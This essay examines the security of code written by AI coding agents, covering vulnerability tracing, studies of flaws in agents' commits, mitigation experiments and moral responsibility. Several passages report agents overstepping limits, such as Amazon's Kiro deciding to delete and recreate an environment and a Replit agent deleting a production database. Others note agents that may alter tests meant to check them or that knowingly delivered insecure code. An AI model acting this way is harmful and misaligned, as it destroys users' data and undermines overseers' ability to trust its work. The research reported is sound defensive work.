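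In the 1950s, FORTRAN replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code with automatic translation, and few programmers today read the machine code their tools produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* compares this change to AI-written code but also explains where the comparison fails. A compiler translates precise instructions, whereas a coding agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work. The case study examines a project where people could not realistically read all the code and had to find other ways to control the result.

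Replacing readers with tests also works only if the tests are good. According to *Vibe Coding*, generated tests that run and pass are still worse at catching faults than tests written by people. Sandoval and colleagues audited their students' programs by hand because the available scanning tools missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms. Having another model review the code does not automatically make human reviewers better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews helped experts find more minor problems but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time.

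The critics are probably right that nobody can carefully read every line at the volumes agents now produce, and that a company that requires it will mostly get approvals from people who haven't read the code. Reviewers could instead read much less code and choose it better, starting with the code that controls access to customers' data and the tests that protect it. Half of the developers in Wu's survey already required extra human review for high-risk changes.

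At the heating company, a test that logs in as a second user would catch the missing check however many changes the agent makes. But somebody still has to decide what the test should expect, including whether a landlord may change the heating in a tenant's flat.

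## Vulnerabilities and outages traced to generated code in use

Flaws that get past tests and reviewers reach customers, and some later appear in public vulnerability records. A CVE record doesn't normally identify who or what wrote the faulty code, so researchers have to reconstruct the code's history to find out whether a model wrote it.

### From a public record back to a model

*Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab has traced to AI coding tools in open-source software, whose history anyone can read. Suppose the heating company had published its server code and somebody had reported the missing ownership check. The lab's software would start from the advisory, the public notice about the flaw, and look for the commit that fixed it. It would then run git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, on the code that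 the fix replaced. This should lead to the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit had a coding tool's signature, such as a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line or a bot's email address, the lab's software would use a language model to check whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

The search can fail at every step. Many flaws never get a public record, because providers of online services often repair them without requesting a CVE (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The audit of 200 vibe-coded applications found more than a thousand vulnerabilities on live sites, and probably few of them have a CVE. One record can also cover many products. CVE-2025-48757, for example, covers exposed databases in sites built with Lovable. Other records are false. The software company JFrog found that an AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository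 (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

Even a sound vulnerability record may have no public fix to start from. SSLab had a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned.

Git blame can then point to the wrong commit. If a colleague had later renamed a variable in the heating app's login line, the command would attribute the line to the colleague. Missing checks are especially hard to trace, because git blame only works on lines that exist. The heating app's repair edits an existing line, so the command has something to trace. Many projects also combine all the commits in a pull request into one, which can hide which of them an agent wrote. SSLab's software tries to recover the original commits from GitHub.

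The final judgement about cause can be wrong too. According to the project's GitHub page, the first screening has a precision of about 80%, so presumably about one in five of the cases it keeps is a mistake. A model with access to the project's full history then investigates the remaining cases.

The weakest step is the signature an agent leaves on its commits, which is optional. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them turn theirs off. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without signatures. The researchers hid the signatures in 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and trained detectors on what was left. Given one agent's commit and one person's, the best detector ranked the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so most flagged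 commits were apparent false alarms. At best, a third were known to be an agent's. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been agents' commits that never had a signature.

The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10, a difference that a user could easily remove. A detector given only the code ranked the pair correctly about 72% of the time. SSLab is now building models to recognise AI-written code without signatures, and these results suggest that such models would often attribute code to the wrong author.

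### What the Vibe Security Radar has found

SSLab's records begin in May 2025. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases for 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. There were 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The latest published count seems to be 78 cases up to March 24, 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity.

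Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He bases the estimate on projects such as OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people connect to their chat services. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers removed most of the signatures, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. If a model had written the faulty code in all 300, OpenClaw's true number would be 15 times the confirmed one. The range of five to ten is an informed guess, because nobody knows how many of the 300 involve code written by a model or how often other projects remove signatures.

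The lab had earlier confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, or less than 0.2%. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao attributes the low count to blind spots in detection rather than to generated code being remarkably safe, because Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. The age of the code probably matters too. People often discover vulnerabilities years after the code was written, so many recent advisories must concern code from before coding agents were common.

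The Radar's count rose from 6 cases to 35 while developers were using agents much more and more people were looking for flaws. In the same three months, four times as many vulnerabilities were reported across GitHub as in the previous 90 days, and more than twice as many people reported them, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). More searching would have raised the Radar's count even if the code had stayed the same, so the increase does not show that the models got worse.

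Comparisons between tools are even less reliable. Of the 35 cases in March, 27 involved Claude Code, 4 GitHub Copilot, 2 Devin, and 1 each Aether and Cursor. Claude Code is widely used and, according to Hanqing Zhao, always leaves a signature, whereas the suggestions Copilot makes as a developer types leave no trace. If two tools each caused 100 vulnerabilities, but 90 of the first tool's faulty commits carried a signature and only 10 of the second's did, even a perfect search for signatures would find nine times as many cases for the first. A vendor could therefore make its record look better just by turning signatures off, which would also make its tool's flaws harder to study.

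### What agents' commits add to established projects

Counting problems per signed commit avoids much of this bias. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits signed by five AI tools, from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity. They ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

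The study found that 9.1% of the commits introduced a total of 484,366 problems. Most were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily break it.

| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share of all problems | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

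About 1.7% of all the commits introduced a security problem. The tools removed slightly more existing code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that most problems that disappear do so within a few months, and those that remain after that tend to stay. But a problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for an unrelated reason. The survival figures combine all types of problems, so they do not show how long security flaws last.

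Two of the researchers checked 99 of the problems by hand and found that about 86% were real, though not necessarily exploitable. In one project, Copilot wrote a command in a form that would let attackers add their own commands if outside text reached it. No outside text reached it at the time, but a human developer later removed the risk.

Among signed commits, Claude's still introduced an average of 0.103 security problems each, more than twice the 0.045 for Copilot's. As with GitGuardian's leak rates, larger commits may explain the difference. In Horikawa and colleagues' collection, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median Copilot commit changed 26.

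The study has no comparison group of human commits, because the researchers could not be sure that unsigned commits were free of AI help. It therefore measures the problems these tools leave in real projects but cannot show whether people would have left fewer.

### Faulty code, excessive permissions and missing safeguards

When a product fails after a company has used a coding agent, the agent may have written faulty code, somebody may have given it too much power, or a safeguard that should have caught the mistake may have been missing. Companies need to know which of these happened so they can prevent a repeat. The cause also matters in deciding who must pay for the damage.

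SSLab traced CVE-2026-32021, a vulnerability in the assistant OpenClaw, to Claude Code. OpenClaw keeps a list of the accounts that may use it through the chat service Feishu. The code was supposed to check the sender's fixed account ID against this list, but it also accepted the display name, which users can change. An attacker could therefore get in by changing their display name to an ID on the list. Unlike the heating endpoint, this code did contain a check, so a reviewer who only looked for one would have missed the flaw.

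Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in Data Formulator, an open-source program from Microsoft. Copilot added an endpoint that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could have allowed SQL injection. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer rewrote it.

Generated code can also break. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote a function that used a variable called `cache` without defining it, so the function failed whenever it ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

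In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This case differs from the previous ones because no public account blames code that an agent had written.

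Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

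The two accounts of the December event are partly compatible, since excessive permissions may have made the deletion possible and the agent may still have chosen it. Amazon argues that the same mistake could have happened with any tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the settings, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the agent's session log.

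Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. The company may still think that AI was not at fault, but by requiring review it acknowledged that one engineer's permissions had been too weak a barrier. A similar problem had arisen in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a service for building applications, had enough access to delete live data and deleted a production database.

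| Incident | Faulty code | Excessive permissions | Safeguard that could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Check accepted a name that users can change | None reported | A test in which an outsider copies an allowed ID |
| Data Formulator | User's text went directly into a database query | None reported | A security scan before merging |
| Firecrawl | Function used an undefined variable | None reported | Any test that ran the function |
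| Amazon Cost Explorer | None reported | Engineer's role was broader than expected | Peer review before changes to production |

The safeguards in the table for the three code faults are inferred from the flaws. The projects may have had such tests and scans and ignored the results. The sources on these faults also do not show what the developer asked for or whether anyone read the change before merging it.

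Evidence of harm is also thin. Hanqing Zhao has said that the vulnerabilities on the Radar "lead to breaches", but the project does not count attacks, only flaws. The accounts of OpenClaw and Data Formulator do not show that an attacker used either flaw, and Amazon reports that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because companies rarely have a reason to announce that an agent wrote the code behind a breach, and outsiders cannot trace the history of private code.

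### Why rising CVE totals do not measure generated code

The number of new CVEs more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers that Markovic reports. It is tempting to blame the growing volume of generated code. But a CVE is dated by when somebody reported the flaw, and the code may be much older:

recorded flaws = existing flaws × share that somebody finds and reports

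Suppose a set of old programs contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws. If researchers find and report 2% of them in a year, they add 200 vulnerability records. If better tools raise the share to 5%, researchers add 500, even though nobody has written any new code.

Most of the rise in reported vulnerabilities in 2026 probably came from people finding more of the flaws that already existed. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 established organisations. It left out less reputable sources, which reduced the risk of counting invented flaws like those JFrog found. The monthly record had been about 490 before April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that easier discovery caused some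 of the increase, and thinks greater interest in looking for flaws may have contributed. The 21 organisations include Linux and OpenSSL, much of whose code long predates coding agents.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models find in other people's software. By November 2, the company and its outside reviewers had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, and 733 had received a public advisory. These reports alone could lead to many more vulnerability records, regardless of whether people or language models wrote the faulty code.

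The Radar's numbers also make generated code an unlikely main cause of the surge, at least early in the year. The top of Hanqing Zhao's range, ten times the 35 cases for March, would be 350, while even January, before the surge, had 5,045 CVEs. However, the estimate covers only open-source software, and generated code may have contributed more since March.

Customers may care more about how many flaws attackers exploit. Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. Only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had been exploited. The researchers suggest attackers may be using AI to turn published patches into working attacks more quickly. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within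 four days of the flaw's publication. A company that ships software therefore has less time to install patches, even if its own code is no worse than before.

To measure the quality of generated code, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code and whether a person or a model wrote it. They could then compare the number of flaws, relative to the amount of code, in human-written and generated code of the same age. CVE records don't have a standard label even for flaws that AI discovered. Horikawa and colleagues want the makers of coding agents to record authorship at each commit, because nobody can reliably recover it afterwards.

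## Technical measures and how much each reduces the risk

A development team can act against insecure code through its requests to the model, the harness and its choice of model, and also before it merges a change and when it releases one. Most researchers test a single measure on their own tasks, so their percentages can't be ranked. In one experiment, however, researchers tested several measures on the same flaws.

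### Seventy flaws, replayed

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) describe the audit of 200 live applications and a follow-up experiment. For the experiment, they randomly picked 70 of the flaws they could recreate, covering every failure mode except hallucination. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature. They then checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw appeared.

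The baseline agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of a family of three, with an ordinary harness and a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. No request mentioned the flaw. With three repeats, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
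| Harness with a security-hardening skill file | 25 | 11.9% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |

Chance had a large influence on the results. In 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration, identical runs produced both secure and insecure code. The two best measures differ by only two runs, which is too few to rank them. The rates also count only the return of one known flaw, so an agent that introduced a different flaw, or failed to build the feature, would apparently count as a success.

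### The request

Asking for production-ready code takes almost no effort, and it cut the rate by more than half. It worked especially well on hidden security rules, the failure mode that includes the heating flaw, where the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. Deng and colleagues think the phrase makes robustness a requirement for finished code. Asking for well-structured code or for a review had little effect.

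Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. Judging by their logs, the agents seem to have followed these instructions literally and used less of their own judgement about security. At the heating company, a developer might have asked for "an endpoint that takes a home number and new settings, loads that home and saves the settings", which describes the faulty function exactly. Deng and colleagues advise users to leave out technical details they do not fully understand, but did not test detailed requests that also state the security rule.

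A model can also work out the relevant rule before any code is written. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the coding task to one model, which lists the types of weakness that could plausibly arise. A program checks the list against MITRE's catalogue and adds the official descriptions and remedies to the request. A second model then writes the code.

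On short tasks designed to invite flaws, six commercial models wrote safe code 21.8% of the time when the request did not mention security, 84.3% when it asked for secure code in general terms, and 95.4% when it named the likely weaknesses. The relevance of the security text mattered more than its length. In a test on smaller open models, naming the likely weaknesses produced safe code 91.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for naming weaknesses picked at random from a catalogue.

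Those figures overstate the method's benefit. Some of the tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe function, and the grader was a small trained model that agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated code. Xu and colleagues also tested the method with one open model, Gemma 4 31B, on BaxBench, which attacks finished applications. The secure pass rate rose from 33.8% to 42.2%, but the functional pass rate fell from 65.9% to 62.0%. The insecure share of working code therefore fell from 49% to 32%, a useful gain but much smaller than the one in the first test.

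In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave 424 risky Python tasks to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and varied the wording of the requests. With stronger security wording, the share of scanner findings in GPT-4o's code that were rated high in severity fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but the share of files with any finding fell only from 76.3% to 72.0%. Security instructions can also change what the program does. In a sample of 15 tasks, GPT-4o replaced or removed something the task explicitly required in 3 cases with the plainest structured request, and in 9 or 10 with the security-oriented ones. The replacements were usually safer, but a developer who needed the original behaviour might not notice the change.

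### The harness

A team can put its security advice into the harness once, so nobody has to remember it for each request. In the replay experiment, the hardened harness included a published skill file of reusable security checks, and the flaw returned about half as often as in the baseline. The rate fell from 13.3% to 3.3% for protections that covered only part of the code. It stayed at 28.6% for postponed security tasks, which are noted in a project's own comments and not in a file of general checks.

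Advice in the harness also fails when the agent recognizes a problem but continues anyway. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness block the agent from completing the task until such a risk is resolved. This would cause some interruptions, including some for false alarms, and would not help in the other 344 runs, where the log contained no explicit recognition of the risk.

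The harness can also limit the damage an agent does while it works. It can run the agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, with a copy of the project, invented customer data and access to only a few approved websites. A malicious package that runs there can steal few keys. The harness can also restrict the agent to the permissions its current task needs. Replit's agent could not have deleted a production database if it had lacked permission to change it.

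Isolation makes development less convenient. Developers must approve exceptions, and a test on invented data can miss a problem that real data would reveal, so teams are tempted to grant broad rights and leave them in place. Isolation also doesn't check the code written in the sandbox, so the heating endpoint would have reached the pull request unchanged.

### The model's training

The replay experiment gives only partial support for the idea that a better model might need less advice. The rate fell from 39.5% with the weakest model to 25.7% with the middle one, but the strongest model had one more failure than the middle one. Over a wider range, stronger models do write safer code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared 13 current models and found that those that solved more programming problems also had higher secure pass rates on BaxBench (a correlation of 0.97). But on SusVibes,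 where agents add features to existing projects, the frontier models' pass rate was still about 40 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

*SecureVibe*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, describes training aimed at this gap. The researchers first compared GPT 5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model, on tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security risk. Among Sol's working solutions, security correlated with writing a relevant protection (0.47), planning for the weakness (0.29) and testing for it (0.20). These correlations are moderate to weak, so an agent that mentions a risk or runs a security test may still deliver insecure code.

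The researchers then trained Qwen on examples of four tasks:

- Build a feature from an ordinary description.
- Build a feature with a hint about the relevant weakness.
- Work out the security requirements from the description before writing code.
- Write tests that tell a vulnerable version from a secure one.

Only 205 of the 1,648 examples concerned planning or writing tests, but they seem to have raised the secure pass rate. On AutoBaxBench, a benchmark of new web applications, the rate was 32.2% with the full mixture and 24.1% with a similar-sized set that excluded them.

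One version of the method continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes its better attempts more likely. An attempt earns a reward according to its result:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No change to the code | −1 |
| A change that cannot be applied | −0.75 |
| Fails both the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
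| Passes both | 1 |

Training depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same task. For an attempt with reward rᵢ, the advantage Aᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. The researchers used groups of eight, but four are enough for an example:

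| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the first group, two attempts are secure, so training discourages the two that work but are insecure. In the second group, no attempt is secure, so training encourages the same kind of insecure code because it is the best in the group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the method discards the group.

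This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. About 30% of attempts passed both sets of tests on AutoBaxBench, but only 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, where the task is to add features to existing projects. A second version of the training is designed for harder tasks. The model makes an attempt without hints, and a copy of it that is given security hints supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next piece of text. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so it can learn even when every attempt in a group failed.

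The table shows the version with the highest secure pass rate on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBench (new applications) | 33.7% → 51.0% | 18.5% → 33.9% | 45% → 33% |
| PatchEval-Gen (existing projects) | 58.3% → 60.0% | 13.3% → 15.3% | 77% → 74% |
| SusVibes, weaknesses absent from the training tasks | 20.5% → 38.5% | 7.7% → 19.2% | 63% → 50% |

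The training also raised Qwen's score on a general coding benchmark from 60.9% to as much as 65.0%, so it did not reduce general coding ability. But Qwen gained only two points on PatchEval-Gen, which is closer to the heating company's situation than AutoBaxBench is. Qwen learned partly from examples by stronger models, so a frontier model might gain less. The heating company can choose a model with such training, but it can't add the training to a closed model itself.

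### Checks before merging

Many teams run static analysis on an agent's code and send the warnings back to the agent to fix. Kadam tested a loop that returned up to three warnings per round and kept a revision only if the visible tests still passed and the number of warnings fell. Compared with a single attempt, the loop cut security warnings per thousand lines by 61–65%, but the secure pass rate on BaxBench rose by only 3 to 6 points.

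Part of even that gain came from spending more computing time. The loop called the model up to four times, so Kadam compared it with a simpler use of four calls, which was to generate four solutions and keep the one that passed the visible tests with the fewest warnings. He also tested a reviewer agent, which had a separate context and a list of criteria. These are the secure pass rates on BaxBench:

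| Model | One attempt | Static analysis loop | Reviewer agent | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5% | 61.5% | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.4% | 30.5% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.0% | 38.4% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30.2% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 37.1% |

Differences of less than about four points could be due to chance. Neither the loop nor the reviewer clearly beat choosing the best of four attempts on any model. The loop may also make the code less likely to work. On programming tasks in whole projects, Opus 5.5 solved 66% with the loop and 75% without it.

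Combining a scanner with a second model removes more warnings. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had one Claude model write Python code, another look for weaknesses, and the first repair what the second found. Scanner warnings fell by an average of 42% across four models, or 57% when the first model was also given the scanners' results. But between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of warning. The 57% is partly circular, because the same scanners were used to guide the repairs and to measure them. The test covered nine types of weakness, but not missing ownership checks.

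Detection tools can miss vulnerable code or flag safe code, and vendors usually advertise whichever error rate looks better. Xu and colleagues tested several tools on 800 short programs, half of them vulnerable. CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, classified 50% correctly, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.5 flagged 91% of the vulnerable programs, but also 76% of the safe ones. A team that receives so many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

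An audit can filter out many of these alarms by testing them against the whole application. In Deng and colleagues' audit, an agent did this and cut 2,125 candidates to 1,287, of which people rejected only about 100. Producing the first reports took about 39 minutes of computing time per application on average. A small company could run such an audit before every major release, though it would still need somebody able to judge the results. Broken access control was the most common type of flaw the audit found, so this method can find missing checks that ordinary scanners overlook.

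### Memory-safe languages and formal proof

Some measures rule out a type of flaw. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust normally prevent the memory overruns that C allows, either by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program when it tries to access memory out of bounds. This protects human-written and generated code equally well and does not depend on a reviewer. The main difficulty is old code written in unsafe languages, which a team must either rewrite or keep calling from the new code despite its remaining risks.

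A memory-safe language does not prevent security flaws in a program's logic. The six commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested wrote safe code on 8% of the C++ tasks, 17% of the Python tasks and 40% of the Java tasks when requests did not mention security. The tasks differed between languages, so the differences in these rates do not measure the effect of the language. But the low rate for Python, which is memory-safe, is consistent with the heating app example, where the faulty endpoint is also written in Python.

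Formal proof can cover decisions too. A person or a model writes the required property as a mathematical statement, and a proof tool checks that the program satisfies it for every possible input. For the heating app, the statement could be:

```text
for every user u and every home h:
    if change_settings(u, h) succeeds, then owner(h) = u
```

A proof covers all users and homes, not just those somebody chose to test. The proof would fail for the faulty endpoint, and the tool might return a counterexample, such as the stranger's account with home 20417. The proof could succeed for the corrected endpoint if the login function and the database behave as assumed.

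Language models can do much of the work of writing a proof, and the tool rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The statement being proved is harder to get right. If the agent wrote that too, it might prove only that every successful request comes from a logged-in user, which is true even of the faulty endpoint. Most commercial software also changes quickly and relies on many outside services, each of which adds an assumption to the proof. A company would probably benefit most from using proof on a small, stable part of the product, such as the code that decides who may access which records.

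### Limits at release

The heating company's server probably uses one database account that can change every home's records, so a single missing check exposes them all. Many databases offer row-level security, which applies a rule to each record about who may read or change it. The database would then have rejected the stranger's request even though the endpoint let it through, provided the company had written the rule correctly and the server passed the user's identity to the database. In the exposed databases behind sites built with Lovable, the row-level rules were inadequate, and attackers could read users' data without logging in.

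In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of customers, monitors it for problems and then extends it to the rest. If there are problems, the company rolls back to the previous version. This works well for obvious faults, such as Firecrawl's function that failed every time it ran. The company needs a way to measure problems and has to support two versions for a while.

The missing ownership check would produce no errors, because the server treats the stranger's request as a success. A staged release could also protect customers less than it appears to. If the company offers the new feature to 1% of its 20,000 customers, the stranger is unlikely to be among those 200. But if he is, he can change the settings of all 20,000 homes, because the server accepts any home number. An alarm for accounts that change many homes would detect a script that tries home numbers in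 order, but not a single request for one home. Once the family complained, a rollback could remove the flaw in minutes. It would not repair the pipes, and the company could restore the deleted records only from a separate backup.

### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

AI models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), they found fewer than 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. They can also find weakened protections as well as faulty code. In *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, Ticong (2026) reports that the issues, found across 25 projects, included protections that had been silently disabled.

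A customer is safer only after somebody repairs the flaw and installs the repair. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of its reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the figures for November 2. Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

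| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Excluding the duplicates and withdrawn reports, 217 of 5,276 findings (4.1%) were marked fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total, and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

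The ledger almost certainly undercounts repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, about twice the number marked fixed, and Anthropic counted 733 findings with a public advisory by the same date. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. Even if all 733 findings with advisories had been fixed, most of the reported findings would still be unfixed.

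Checking the reports is part of the delay. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent unverified reports to some maintainers who asked for them, leaving those maintainers to do the checking. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, while nine were still awaiting a decision.

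Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it seem to do better at patching. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The heating company can likewise assign a developer to a finding in its own code the same day. But when the flaw is in an open-source package it depends on, it has to wait for a volunteer to fix it or make the repair itself.

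### Which measures would have stopped the stranger

For the missing ownership check, the measures compare roughly as follows. These judgements are inferences from the evidence above, because nobody has tested the measures on this app.

| Measure | Effect on the heating flaw | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for production-ready code | Probably prevents it | The agent working out that homes have owners |
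| Naming likely weaknesses | Probably prevents it | The first model listing missing ownership checks |
| Security skill file in the harness | Probably prevents it | The file covering access checks on the server |
| Isolating the agent | None | |
| Standard static analysis | Probably misses it | A custom rule would find it |
| AI audit of the whole application | Probably finds it | Somebody to judge and repair the findings |
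| Memory-safe language | None | |
| Formal proof | Finds it | A person stating the ownership rule |
| Row-level security | Blocks the request | A correct rule in the database |
| Staged release and rollback | Shortens the exposure | Somebody noticing the attack |

Combining measures should help, but how much is uncertain. Flaws from hidden security rules returned in 9.1% of runs with the hardened harness, compared with 24.2% in the baseline. In tests by Sun and colleagues, agents asked about bugs in their own code identified the vulnerability about 70% of the time. If a later audit caught the same share of the remaining flaws, about 2.7% of runs would still leave a vulnerability (9.1% × 0.3).

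That figure is probably too optimistic, because the flaws that survive the first measure may be the hardest for models to detect. A model that fails to identify who owns a home while writing the code may fail again during the audit. Row-level security avoids this problem once the company has written the rule, because the database applies the rule to every request, including those to endpoints an agent writes later.

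## Who is morally responsible for code that no person wrote

The stranger who switched off the family's heating did it on purpose and deserves more blame than anyone at the heating company. But he could do it only because the company had released an endpoint without an ownership check. A developer asked a language model for that endpoint and merged it, and a colleague approved it. Neither of them wrote it or meant any harm.

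### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known the relevant facts or been at fault for not knowing them. A driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't to blame for losing control, but one who ignored the warning light for a week can be blamed.

Delegating work to a coding agent weakens both conditions. A programmer who types an endpoint chooses every line of it, whereas the heating developer chose only the wording of the request and the agent's permissions. The developer also knows less about the code, because it comes without reasons. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complain that no person formed the intent behind generated code, so reviewers have to reconstruct it with nobody to ask. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration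 of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (2025) describes a shift from complete comprehension to accepted partial understanding, and someone who accepts not fully understanding a program has made a decision.

Causing harm, deserving blame for it and having to repair it are also different things. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a model that writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment system. A developer skims the change and approves it, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo argues that the party that produced the faulty line, the one that should have caught it and the one that must get the student enrolled can all be different.

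In the heating app case, too, the reviewer's approval was one cause of the flood, but whether the reviewer deserves blame depends on what they could have noticed in the time they had. The company owes the family an explanation and a repair even if none of its staff deserve blame, much as a shop should replace a faulty kettle even if its staff did nothing wrong. How much money the company owes is a legal question.

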